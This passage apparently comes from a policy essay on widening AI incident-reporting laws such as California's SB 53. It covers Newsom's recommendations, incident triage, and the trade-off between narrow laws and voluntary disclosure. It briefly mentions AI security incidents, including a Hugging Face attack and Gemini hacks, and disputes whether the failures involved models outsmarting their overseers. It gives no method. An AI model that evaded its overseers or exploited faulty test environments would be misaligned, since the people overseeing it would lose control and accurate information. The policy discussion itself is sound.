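Governor Newsom's recommendations of 18 November included expanded incident reporting, independent safety testing at every stage of a model's development, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California could therefore start rewriting its definition of a reportable incident just as New York and Illinois begin enforcing theirs.

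*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Triage means sorting reports by urgency and deciding who needs to see them. The report's summary doesn't discuss the length of the deadline, but triage affects how much a short deadline helps. A report that arrives in 72 hours and sits unread for three weeks is no better than one that arrives in 15 days and is read immediately.

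Triage matters most for reports from the public, because anyone who has had an alarming conversation with a chatbot can use the same portal as the developers. If SB 53 produces too many reports, the excess will probably come from the public.

### The case for leaving the laws narrow

Narrow laws have been easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law. California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 but removed it before passage. Reopening the definition of a critical safety incident would also reopen the law's other compromises, at a time when Congress is considering whether to override state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill called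 FRONTIER that combines incident reporting with limits on state law.

This argument was stronger before July 2026. OpenAI now supports a wider law, the incoming governor has promised one, and Illinois has passed the independent audit requirement that California dropped.

Cost is a weaker objection to a wider reporting duty. OpenAI has said its new safeguards cause "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the chief executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Both were talking about monitoring and security, which are expensive. A short report about an incident a company has already investigated costs little, so legislators could widen the reporting duty without imposing the monitoring and security requirements.

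A better objection is that a law enforcing existing cybersecurity standards might prevent more harm than one that collected reports after incidents. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the recent failures to faulty test environments, not to models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and argues that cybersecurity standards many years old would have prevented them. But Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime. The two approaches are compatible, since officials need reports to find out whether companies follow the standards.

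Supporters of narrow laws can also point out that developers have published a lot voluntarily. Outsiders learned far more from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research than they would have from a confidential report to Cal OES. A wider duty might lead companies to file a short, guarded report with the state and publish nothing, though nobody has evidence yet on whether this would happen. Legislators could reduce the risk by letting agencies publish more than an annual summary, but companies would then have more to lose by reporting.

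But voluntary disclosure has been selective. Google commented on the Gemini hacks only when a newspaper asked, and Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Waiting for better evidence before widening the laws would also mean relying on voluntary disclosure, because under the present definition developers don't have to report most of the events that would supply that evidence.
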